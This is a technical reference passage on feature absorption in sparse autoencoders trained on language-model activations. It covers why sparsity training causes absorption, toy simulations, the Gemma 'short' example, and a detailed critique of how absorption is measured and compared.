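# Reducing feature absorption in sparse autoencoders without nested dictionaries

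## What is feature absorption, and why does sparse training produce it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to find out which concepts the model is representing at a given moment. The language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. The SAE rebuilds that vector as a sum of a few pieces. Ideally, each piece stands for one concept that a person can name.

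Feature absorption is a fault in the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. A feature that appears to stand for a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", fails to activate on certain words that do start with S, because a more specific feature, such as the one for the word "short", already includes that concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the pressure for sparsity in SAE training. The best-known remedy so far is to nest several SAEs inside one another. Other researchers have tried different activation functions, extra penalties, changes to training and tree-shaped designs. These remedies are hard to judge without understanding why ordinary training causes absorption.

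### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons are poor units for explaining a language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. If only a few concepts are present at once, a method that looks for sparse combinations may recover the directions.

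An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a list z of numbers, none of them negative. The decoder then uses z to produce x̂, an approximation of x. In slightly simplified notation, the version that Bricken and colleagues trained is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a *latent*. A latent's encoder direction (its row of E) determines when it fires and how strongly. When it fires, it adds its decoder direction (its column of D) to the output, scaled by how strongly it fires. People often call the set of decoder directions a dictionary. The number of latents is the SAE's *width*, which is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues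 used widths from 512 to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over many inputs,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared error measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the input x. The other term in the loss is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of all latent activations times a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x in endless ways, because it has more latents than x has dimensions, and most of those ways would use hundreds of latents at once and be uninterpretable. Researchers want to keep *L0*, the average number of latents active on an input, low, but a count provides no useful gradient, so they use the L1 penalty as a smooth substitute.

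Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing what the SAE represents, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

Earlier papers often used "feature" both for a concept in the language model and for a hidden unit of the SAE. Chanin and colleagues use *feature* only for a concept that the language model itself represents, and call the hidden unit a *latent*. A latent may or may not match a feature. In absorption, a latent looks very much as if it matches a feature but doesn't.

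### Parents, children and holes

Many concepts form hierarchies. The word "short" starts with S, but so do many other words. Chanin and colleagues call "starts with S" the *parent* feature and "short" the *child*, which is never present without the parent. Such pairs are common; for example, dogs are animals and three is a number. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post that followed up the original work with small simulations, remarks that it is difficult to think of a concept with no such relation to any other.

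An SAE can represent the word "short" by firing two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". If the decoder direction of the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can produce the same output with only the "short" latent active. Sparse training favors this solution because it uses fewer active latents. The "starts with S" latent then fires on words that start with S except "short", and a person who looks through the inputs on which it fires most strongly would probably not notice the exception.

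The problem is worse when there are no known correct labels. A first-letter latent is easy to check against the spelling of each word. But with bias or deceptive behaviour, which Chanin and colleagues give as examples of what one would want to track, a detector could miss cases for a long time without anyone noticing.

Wider SAEs have room for more specific latents, which can stop a general latent from firing on the cases they cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

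Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting and feature composition. *Feature splitting* divides one general concept among several narrower latents that a reader can still recognise. In an SAE for the bottom layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This is arguably harmless, since the two latents together still cover the letter and neither represents anything else. *Feature composition* merges independent concepts, as when an SAE has a latent for "red triangle" where the language model represents "red" and "triangle" separately. Absorption requires a parent and a child concept, and it leaves a general latent that seems to cover the whole parent concept but misses some cases.

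### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case that absorption reduces what SAE training minimises. Take a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂, two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An input is the sum of whichever features are present, each at strength 1. Write p₁₁ for the probability that parent and child are both present, and p₁₀ for the probability of the parent alone. The child never occurs alone. Ignore the offsets b and c, and give the SAE one latent for each feature, with weights that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

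| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches its feature exactly. As δ grows, the child's latent adds more of the parent's direction to the output, and the parent's latent subtracts more of the child from its input.

Suppose first that only the parent is present, so the input is f₁. The parent's latent computes (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1, because f₁·f₁ = 1 and f₂·f₁ = 0. The child's latent computes f₂·f₁ = 0 and stays off. The output is f₁, which matches the input.

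Now let both be present, with input f₁ + f₂. The parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent at 1. The decoder adds up

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

and the δ cancels. If neither feature is present, neither latent fires and the output is zero. So reconstruction is perfect on every input that can occur, whatever the value of δ. The only input on which an absorbing SAE would go wrong is f₂ by itself, where it would add in some parent that is not there, and the hierarchy rules that input out.

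The penalty does depend on δ. An input with parent and child costs (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ in total activation, and an input with the parent alone costs 1, which makes the expected L1 cost

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The slope of the expected sparsity penalty with respect to δ is −p₁₁. The reconstruction error stays at zero as δ changes, so increasing absorption always lowers the loss if parent and child ever occur together. For example, if the child appears on 5% of inputs and the parent appears alone on another 20%, then p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The expected penalty is then 0.30 with no absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

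The proof shows only that the loss falls as δ rises within one family of SAE weights. It does not show that training leads to weights in that family. It also assumes that features have fixed strengths and follow a strict hierarchy, which is unlikely to hold in real language models.

A further worry concerns the length of the decoder directions. In the proof, the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, from 1 up to √2, so that the same activation adds more to the output. This is the very thing that Bricken and colleagues prevent by holding the length at 1, and one could suspect that the whole saving comes from breaking their rule. To check, divide the child's decoder direction by its length, √(1 + δ²), and multiply the latent's activation by the same amount so that the output stays put. An input with both features then costs

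(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.414 at δ = 1. The saving shrinks but survives. The table gives the cost under both conventions, and also the number of active latents. The recalculation with unit-length directions and the count of latents are this reference's own calculations and do not come from the paper.

| On an input with parent and child | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
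| L1 cost, as in the proof | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| L1 cost, decoder directions of length 1 | 2 | 1.618 | 1.414 |
| Active latents | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the same probabilities as before, the expected L1 penalty under unit-length directions falls from 0.30 to about 0.271 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A small increase in δ reduces the penalty more than three times as much near δ = 0 as near δ = 1, so even a modest opposing force could stop absorption partway.

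L0, the number of active latents, behaves differently. For any δ below 1 the parent's latent still fires, so L0 on such an input remains 2. It drops to 1 only when absorption is complete. An L0 penalty therefore doesn't reward partial absorption, whereas an L1 penalty pushes steadily towards absorption from the start. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in toy SAEs that control L0 directly.

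### What happens in small simulations

Chanin and colleagues used a very easy task to test whether training arrives at the absorbing solution. They generated synthetic data from four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with exactly four latents on 100 million samples. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%.

When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, one latent per feature. The researchers then changed only one condition, so that one of the rare features (the child) could occur only when the common feature did, still at an overall rate of 5%. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component along the child's direction, and it stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent learned to output the sum of the two features.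 The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before, which indicates that the hierarchy caused the damage, rather than a general weakness in the training.

The sample activations in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* agree with the unit-length calculation. When the parent and child features are both present, the parent's latent is 0 and the child's is 1.42, close to the calculated value of √2 (about 1.414).

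This is *full* absorption. Two changes to the toy world produced *partial* absorption, in which the parent's latent still fires but too weakly, and the child's latent makes up the difference. One change was to let the parent's strength vary from input to input. (The paper gives a variance of 0.1, while the post gives a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a good deal less variation.) The other was to loosen the hierarchy, so that the child came with the parent 95% of the time and alone in the remaining 5%. These are some of the activations that the paper and the post report:

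| Toy world | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, fixed strengths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
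| Child alone 5% of the time | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Same, with a larger L1 penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Same, with a larger L1 penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

The rows with varying strength make sense because an absorbing latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust the parent separately. Chanin and colleagues explain the weak firing of the parent's latent as a correction, which adds back whatever the child's latent did not supply of the parent. The formula from the last section fits their figures closely if δ is about 0.78 (again this reference's own arithmetic). The parent's latent then supplies 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, 0.12 when it is 0.90, and nothing when it is 0.75, because at that strength the child's latent has already supplied slightly too much.

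When the child sometimes occurs alone, absorption does increase reconstruction error. The paper's figures for that case correspond to a δ of about 0.33. Given an input with only the child, such an SAE includes roughly 0.3 of the absent parent in its reconstruction, and that error limits how far δ can rise. The limit depends on the sparsity penalty, however. In the post, raising the L1 weight from 0.005 to 0.02 in the same setup brought back full absorption. That SAE's activation of 0.70 on inputs with only the child implies that it reconstructs them as about half of the child and half of the absent parent. An imperfect hierarchy therefore offers some protection against absorption, but raising the penalty to get a sparser SAE can easily remove it.

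In all of these cases, the child is subtracted from the parent latent's encoder direction but not its decoder direction, and the parent is added to the child latent's decoder direction but not its encoder direction. Absorption therefore depends on the encoder and decoder being free to differ. Bricken and colleagues had left them free on purpose because they saw that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions tilted away from each other, which helped keep each latent from firing on the other's inputs. When *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* forced the encoder and decoder to share weights, absorption disappeared in both the four-feature setup and a harder one with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction in the harder setup was no longer perfect.

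A later post, *Broken Latents*, reports that SAEs with tied weights on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to suffer from absorption or something similar, and that tied weights fail even in toy settings when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. (A shortage of latents also causes a separate error, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes parts of several correlated features.) Success in a toy setting with four latents is therefore weak evidence that tying the weights fixes absorption, though such settings are much better for showing what causes it.

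### "Short" in a real language model

The example of "short" comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. To find where the language model represents first letters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S" in the activations. Latent 6510 aligned with this probe far better than any other latent. It detected S-words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1) and fired on nearly every word one would expect.

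It did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. The probe still classified the token as an S-word, and the language model could still output its first letter, so the information must somehow have been reaching the rest of the model.

On the face of it latent 1085 is a poor candidate for that route. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of just 0.12 with the probe, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Latent 6510 scores about five times as high. But latent 1085 also fires about five times as strongly, and the two factors roughly cancel, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have. (The paper compares the two activations "on the _short token", which cannot be quite literal given that latent 6510 is off there. Presumably the comparison is with its usual strength on other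 S-words.)

The cosine may be lower than the 0.71 between a fully absorbing latent and the parent in the toy worlds because the toys give parent and child equal strength. If the "short" content of the activation is several times stronger than its first-letter content, a latent that carries both will point mostly towards "short". Absorption also saves more of the parent's sparsity penalty in that case. With a child five times as strong as its parent and decoder directions of length 1, separate latents have a total penalty of 5 + 1 = 6, while one merged latent has a penalty of √26, or about 5.1. Merging therefore avoids 90% of the penalty the parent's latent would have added, compared with 59% when the strengths are equal. This calculation is also this reference's own, and the real strengths are unknown, but it suggests why tiny traces of a general feature might turn up in so many specific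 latents.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the language model uses that small component. They prompted it to name the first letter of a word, set one latent at a time to zero on the token "short", and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the wrong letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while the effect for every other latent was well below 0.5. When they removed only the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The latent for the word "short" therefore seems to carry the word's first-letter information.

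Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, two other small open models. Wider and sparser SAEs tended to have more absorption, as we would expect if sparsity causes it. Adjusting width and L0 reduced absorption somewhat but did not eliminate it.

### The nested baseline

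Solutions with and without absorption reconstruct the full input equally well, so one way to tell them apart in training is to require more than one reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues does this. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents in a fixed order, divided into five blocks. The loss adds up five squared errors, the first for a reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents alone, the second for one from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, the smallest reconstruction of the word "short" cannot use the "short" latent, so it lacks the "starts with S" feature if the parent's latent stays off. Each reconstruction that includes the parent's latent but not the child's then adds δ² to the squared error, which for a small λ outweighs the L1 saving unless δ is small too (this reference's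 own calculation). At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a common design that sets the average L0 directly. Their SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. The nesting also protects a parent only from children in later blocks, not from those in the same block. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the design as a strong candidate for work with large dictionaries, but not a full cure for the faults of SAEs. An alternative without nested dictionaries has to compare well with it on absorption, reconstruction and training time.

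## How is absorption measured, and what can a lower score hide?

Researchers can measure absorption only for a concept whose correct labels they already know, and most use the first letter of a word. Two metrics use this first-letter task: the *absorption rate*, which Chanin and colleagues introduced in 2024, and the *absorption fraction*, which comes from the 2025 benchmark suite SAEBench. The two can give very different results for the same SAE, and a change to an SAE can lower either score without fixing the absorption itself.

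### The first-letter task

The words used are single tokens that contain only English letters, sometimes with a leading space. Chanin and colleagues give the language model a prompt with a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then an unsolved one for a word such as "dog", which the model should complete with D. They record the model's activation vector at the token "dog" and train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the other 20% for testing.

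The probe is the reference for whether an activation vector encodes a word's first letter. If the probe detects the letter but the SAE's latents for that letter don't activate, those latents failed to capture information that was present. Words whose first letter the probe cannot detect don't count against the SAE.

### The 2024 absorption rate

The first step is deciding which latents are supposed to detect the letter. Chanin and colleagues use *k-sparse probing*, which trains a probe on the SAE's latents instead of the activation vector and keeps only the k latents with the largest weights. They start with one latent and add more, up to 15. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat it as a harmless split of the concept and include it in the *main latents*. For the letter L, one latent covers lowercase and another covers capitals. Adding the second latent raised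 F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

Next come the false negatives. These are test tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. (If a letter has more than 200 of them, a random 200 will do.)

A silent main latent could simply be a bad detector, so the last step looks for another latent that does its job. For each active latent, Chanin and colleagues estimate the effect of setting it to zero, measured as in their test on "short". Their estimate uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from zero to the actual activation. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The latent for "short" passes both tests easily. Then

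absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking through examples. They think any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well.

Because the rule depends on how the model's answer changes when latents are set to zero, the metric fails in the later layers of the language model. To answer the prompt about "dog", Gemma-2-2B has to carry the first letter from the position of "dog" to the end of the prompt, where it writes its answer. Its attention layers have done this by about layer 18 (the layers run from 0 to 25). After that, setting latents to zero at "dog" has almost no effect on the answer, so the metric would find no absorption, however often the main latents failed to fire on words they should detect. Chanin and colleagues therefore stop at layer 17.

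The measured rate is probably too low even in the early layers. It misses partial absorption, because a token isn't counted as a false negative if a main latent fires on it at all, however weakly. It also misses cases where two or three latents absorb the feature together, because no single latent then has a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues accept this because they wanted to show beyond doubt that absorption exists, and they call their metric a conservative baseline.

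### SAEBench's absorption fraction

Chanin and colleagues also outlined a looser version of their metric that would replace the ablation with a projection onto the probe, let several latents absorb together, and let the main latents fire weakly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made all three changes in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Chanin helped write the absorption evaluation, which researchers now usually use to report absorption scores for new SAE designs.

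Let x be the activation vector at the test token and p the probe direction, with length 1. A latent that fires at strength z and has decoder direction d supplies z(d·p) of the letter's direction. Add this up over the main latents and call the sum M. Add it up over the absorbing latents and call that sum A. A token receives a score only if three conditions hold:

1. The probe classifies the token's first letter correctly.
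2. The main latents supply less than the activation vector contains, so M < x·p.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a share τ_pa of what the activation vector contains, so A/(x·p) ≥ τ_pa.

A latent outside the main set can count as absorbing only if its own contribution is positive and its cosine similarity with the probe is at least τ_ps. A further setting, A_max, caps how many such latents may count. The token's score is then

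A / (A + M)

and any token that fails a condition scores 0. The absorption fraction is the average over all test tokens that the probe gets right. No ablation is involved, so the metric works at every layer.

The published defaults disable most of these safeguards. Karvonen and colleagues set τ_pa to 0, a threshold that any sum of positive numbers meets. They set τ_ps to −1, the lowest value a cosine can have, and A_max to the number of latents in the SAE. As a result, any active latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if its projection is positive, even if the latent is unrelated to spelling.

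The formula ignores negative contributions, which can matter because decoder directions overlap a little by chance. As an invented example, suppose x·p is 1 and the main latents contribute 0.99 of it. Thirty unrelated latents each add 0.01 of the letter's direction, and another thirty each subtract 0.01. These small contributions cancel, but A counts only the positive ones, so A is 0.30 and the token scores 0.30/1.29, or about 0.23. If the main latents contributed 1.01 instead, condition 2 would fail and the score would drop to 0. In real SAEs, chance overlap may produce a much lower score than in this example. Running the metric on random directions is one way to check.

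### How the metrics score the same token

The toy SAE from the proof of absorption shows how much the metrics can differ. On a token with δ = 0.5, the parent's latent (the main latent) supplies half of the parent's direction, and the child's latent supplies the other half. Because the main latent supplies less than the full amount, the token qualifies and scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The 2024 metric counts no absorption here because the main latent fired.

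| δ | Parent's latent supplies | Child's latent supplies | SAEBench score | 2024 metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not absorbed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not absorbed |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | not absorbed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | absorbed, if ablation confirms it |

A remedy that moved every token from δ = 1 to δ = 0.9 would bring the 2024 rate down to zero but hardly change the absorption fraction. The latent would then work as a detector if a weak signal is enough, but switching it off would still leave nine tenths of the concept in place.

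The absorption fraction has the opposite weakness because its average mixes different kinds of damage. It is 0.05 if 5% of tokens are fully absorbed, but also if half of all tokens lose a tenth of the parent's direction to other latents. The parent latent misses tokens in the first case but may miss none in the second. Chanin and colleagues don't claim that either version is better in general, but they prefer the strict one for judging whether a latent works as a classifier. It makes sense to report both wherever the layer allows it.

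### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Many papers describe their setup as that of Chanin and colleagues or of SAEBench but change part of it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, averages only over letters with a probe F1 above 0.6. *Tree SAE* (2026) accepts a latent as a first-letter feature only if its F1 is above 0.4. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) starts with the latent whose encoder direction best matches the probe and adds up to ten more from the 20 best matches. It adds a latent only if that raises the group's F1 by more than 0.03.

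A stricter rule for absorbing latents changes the score even more directly. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026) counts a token only if one latent outside the main set dominates by a ratio of 3. He published this independent project on his blog, with code and a technical report. He calls his projection metric the SAEBench standard, but SAEBench's published defaults don't require any latent to dominate. In the invented example above, with thirty small accidental contributions, the defaults give 0.23 and his rule gives zero.

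Dvořák's replication of the first-letter task on Gemma Scope gave absorption rates about three times lower than SAEBench's for the same type of SAE. He attributes this to Google's better training. He may be right, but a different counting rule could explain part of the gap, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using only the published figures.

An absorption score means little without the settings used to compute it, and a new design needs a baseline that the same researchers scored with the same code. Scores are also easy to misread because Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the absorption fraction, so that higher is better on all of their SAEBench charts. A value of 0.9 on one of these charts is a good result, equivalent to an absorption fraction of 0.1.

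### How a score can fall without a repair

The easiest way to lower absorption is to let more latents fire. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, as with the older metric. In Dvořák's replication on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents, the rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, with no change in design. If a new method settles at a higher L0 than its baseline, some of its reduction in absorption comes from the higher L0 rather than the new design.

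Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 fire on most words that start with the right letter, but also on many that don't. This drawback is easy to overlook because neither metric counts the wrong firings. Both use only tokens that start with the letter in question. If the main latent for S fired on every word, it would never be silent on an S-word, so the 2024 rate for S would be zero.

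Making the SAE smaller also lowers the absorption score. When Karvonen and colleagues went from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. A small SAE with no latent for "short" has lost detail without gaining a better "starts with S" latent. Two SAEs of the same nominal width may also differ in absorption, because some latents never fire and so can't absorb anything. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained three designs on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents each. On test data, 78% of the latents fired at least once in their own design, 76% in a Matryoshka SAE and 66% in a BatchTopK SAE. The number of live latents is therefore a better basis for comparison than the width.

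The choice of main latents can also lower the absorption score without removing the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose a letter's main latent never fires on a wrong word and catches 80% of the right ones, which gives an F1 of 0.889. A more specific latent fires on another 6%. Together they have an F1 of 0.925, and the gain of 0.036 exceeds the threshold of 0.03. The specific latent is therefore added to the main set, and its contribution counts as a success. If it had covered only 4% of the words, the gain would have been about 0.024 and the same behaviour would have counted towards absorption. An SAE that splits "starts with S" into several medium-sized latents can therefore score better than one that has a single broad latent with a few small exceptions, even though the second may be easier to use. The number of main latents per letter shows whether this has happened.

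Finally, a score can be low because the SAE never learned the concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the supposed first-letter latents of ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 fired on only 9% to 70% of the words they should have covered. No other latent absorbed the missed words, so these words did not raise the absorption rate. That rate alone would make these SAEs look fairly good, even though they have no latent that represents the letter.

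SAEBench's default rule would probably give such an SAE a score near 1, whereas the older metric errs towards 0. If many latents each supply a little of the letter's direction and the main latents supply almost none, the default rule counts nearly all of the direction as absorbed, even though the SAE arguably doesn't suffer from absorption at all. Dropping letters below a minimum F1 avoids this problem, but a method could then improve its average by lowering the F1 of its worst letters until they are dropped.

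### What a fair comparison needs

At a minimum, the new SAE and its baseline should have the same L0 and number of live latents, and they should be compared at more than one L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs per method, with L0 ranging from 20 to 200, and giving each a directly comparable baseline, because so many of their scores depend on sparsity. They also trained all their own SAEs on identical data in the same order. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach on GPT-2, with 24,576 decoder columns throughout, and reports average and full absorption across a range of matched sparsities.

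Comparing SAEs at the same L0 also exposes a tradeoff between absorption and reconstruction. An SAE without absorption has to fire two latents on "short" where an absorbing SAE fires one. If both fire the same number in total, the SAE without absorption has one fewer latent for the rest of the activation vector, so we would expect slightly worse reconstruction. If a paper reports much less absorption and no loss of reconstruction at the same L0, the result may be valuable, but it warrants closer checking.

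The comparison also needs several training runs with different random seeds. It is hard to say how many, because there is little public evidence on how much absorption scores vary from run to run. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench in May 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, but reasonably left out the absorption metric on the grounds that it diagnoses one particular fault and does not measure general quality. The field therefore still has no estimate of how large a difference in absorption must be to be credible.

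He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including the default test of how well a single latent detects a concept, a different variant scored best for each seed. Someone who trained each variant once would have gotten a ranking that came mostly from the seed.

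Absorption may well be less noisy than that. Karvonen and colleagues list it among the metrics that differ clearly between designs, with hierarchical SAEs ahead by 30% to 40%. A gap of that size is unlikely to come from the seed alone. But the gains reported for many proposed remedies are much smaller, and whether the seed alone could explain those is still an open question.

Error bars help only if we know what they measure. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, score how well a language model can explain individual latents, and report 0.83 ± 0.15 for their own SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 0.83 ± 0.16 for both baselines. They say the ± values are standard deviations. Since each latent has its own score, these presumably describe how much latents differ from one another rather than the uncertainty about the average.

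The same ambiguity could easily mislead readers of an absorption table. One SAE might score 0.24 ± 0.16 and another 0.22 ± 0.16. If the ± is a standard deviation over 26 letters, the standard error of each average is 0.16/√26, or about 0.03. The gap of 0.02 is then smaller than the uncertainty in either average, though a letter-by-letter comparison might still find a consistent difference. If the ± is a standard deviation over three training runs, the standard error is about 0.09, and the gap is practically no evidence that the SAEs differ. A large spread over letters would not be surprising, because Chanin and colleagues found wide differences in which letters each SAE absorbed.

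The absorption score should also be reported alongside other measures. Precision and recall of the main latents would show whether a detector fires too often or hardly ever. The number of main latents per letter would reveal splitting, and the explained variance would show how much the change worsens reconstruction. Two other SAEBench scores, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, are less useful for this. Both test whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and spares the rest, but Chanin found that in some settings both scores got worse as training went on, and he advises against using either to evaluate SAEs.

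### Do first-letter results generalise?

Even a perfect comparison on first letters covers only 26 closely related concepts. There is little evidence so far on whether a method that helps with spelling would also help people track bias or deception. Results also depend on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that Pythia-160M represents spelling and similar concepts more weakly.

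Dvořák tested last letters on Gemma Scope and found the same steep fall in absorption as L0 rises that appears with first letters. The amount of absorption was comparable, though somewhat higher than for first letters at middle and high L0. Absorption is therefore not limited to first letters, but Dvořák points out that this is still a spelling task.

He then tested a different kind of property, whether a token starts with a capital letter, and the two metrics gave different results. His projection metric flagged 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions, though the 95% intervals (7.7% to 19.1% and 1.4% to 8.1%) overlap slightly. The ablation metric flagged none of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model clearly has the information, since it answers questions about capitalization correctly 91% of the time. The ablation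 metric also did find absorption for spelling at the same layer.

Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption. This is plausible, but the ablation metric may instead have returned zero because both metrics test for a single dominant latent. He suspects that an SAE of this size spreads capitalisation over several latents. If so, the ablation metric would return zero whether or not those latents had taken over from the main one.

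There may also be less absorption of the capital-letter feature to find. Latents like the one for "short" tend to fire on all variants of a word, including "SHORT". Such a latent is a child of "starts with S" but not of "starts with a capital", because it also fires on lowercase words, so absorbing the capital-letter feature would bring little benefit. This can't be the full explanation, though. The same argument would predict less absorption for last letters, since "snake" and "snakes" end differently, and Dvořák didn't find that. His result covers one well-powered property and one family of SAEs, so it is best read as a warning that the metrics may not carry over to new concepts.

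*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) moves further from spelling by using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A family might be "fruit" with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear". However, the paper defines absorption differently, as the SAE dropping the separate children and representing the whole family by one shared direction.

They derive the point at which this becomes worthwhile. Let v be the parent's direction and let each child add v plus a part of its own, αr, where all of these directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. If k children are active at once, the input is

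x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The SAE pays its squared error plus λ for each active latent. With a latent for every child it rebuilds x exactly and pays λk. With a single latent for the parent it pays λ, plus α²k for the children's own parts, which it leaves out. The single latent is cheaper when α²k + λ < λk, which means that λ must exceed

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, so a weaker penalty is enough to merge a family when more of its members appear together. With one active child there is no boundary, because the loss is always lower for the child's latent (λ) than for the parent's (α² + λ). A token such as "short" is only one word, so this theory doesn't apply to the first-letter task. Zhang and colleagues agree that it doesn't predict the kind of gap that Chanin and colleagues measure.

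In direct comparisons of the losses on synthetic data, the boundary held to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this is close to a check of the algebra. Trained SAEs came within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The test on real SAEs used public ones for Pythia-160m. For each family, it measured how well the decoder directions match the parent, minus how well they match the children on average. The theory predicts that this gap is larger for families with a lower λ_c, so the two should be negatively correlated. With family size held constant, the rank correlations were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 on the 50 families used to develop the test, and −0.61 and −0.91 on new families. To check whether any grouping of words would give the same result, the test also swapped in children from other families 500 times. The real families did better than all of these random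 groupings.

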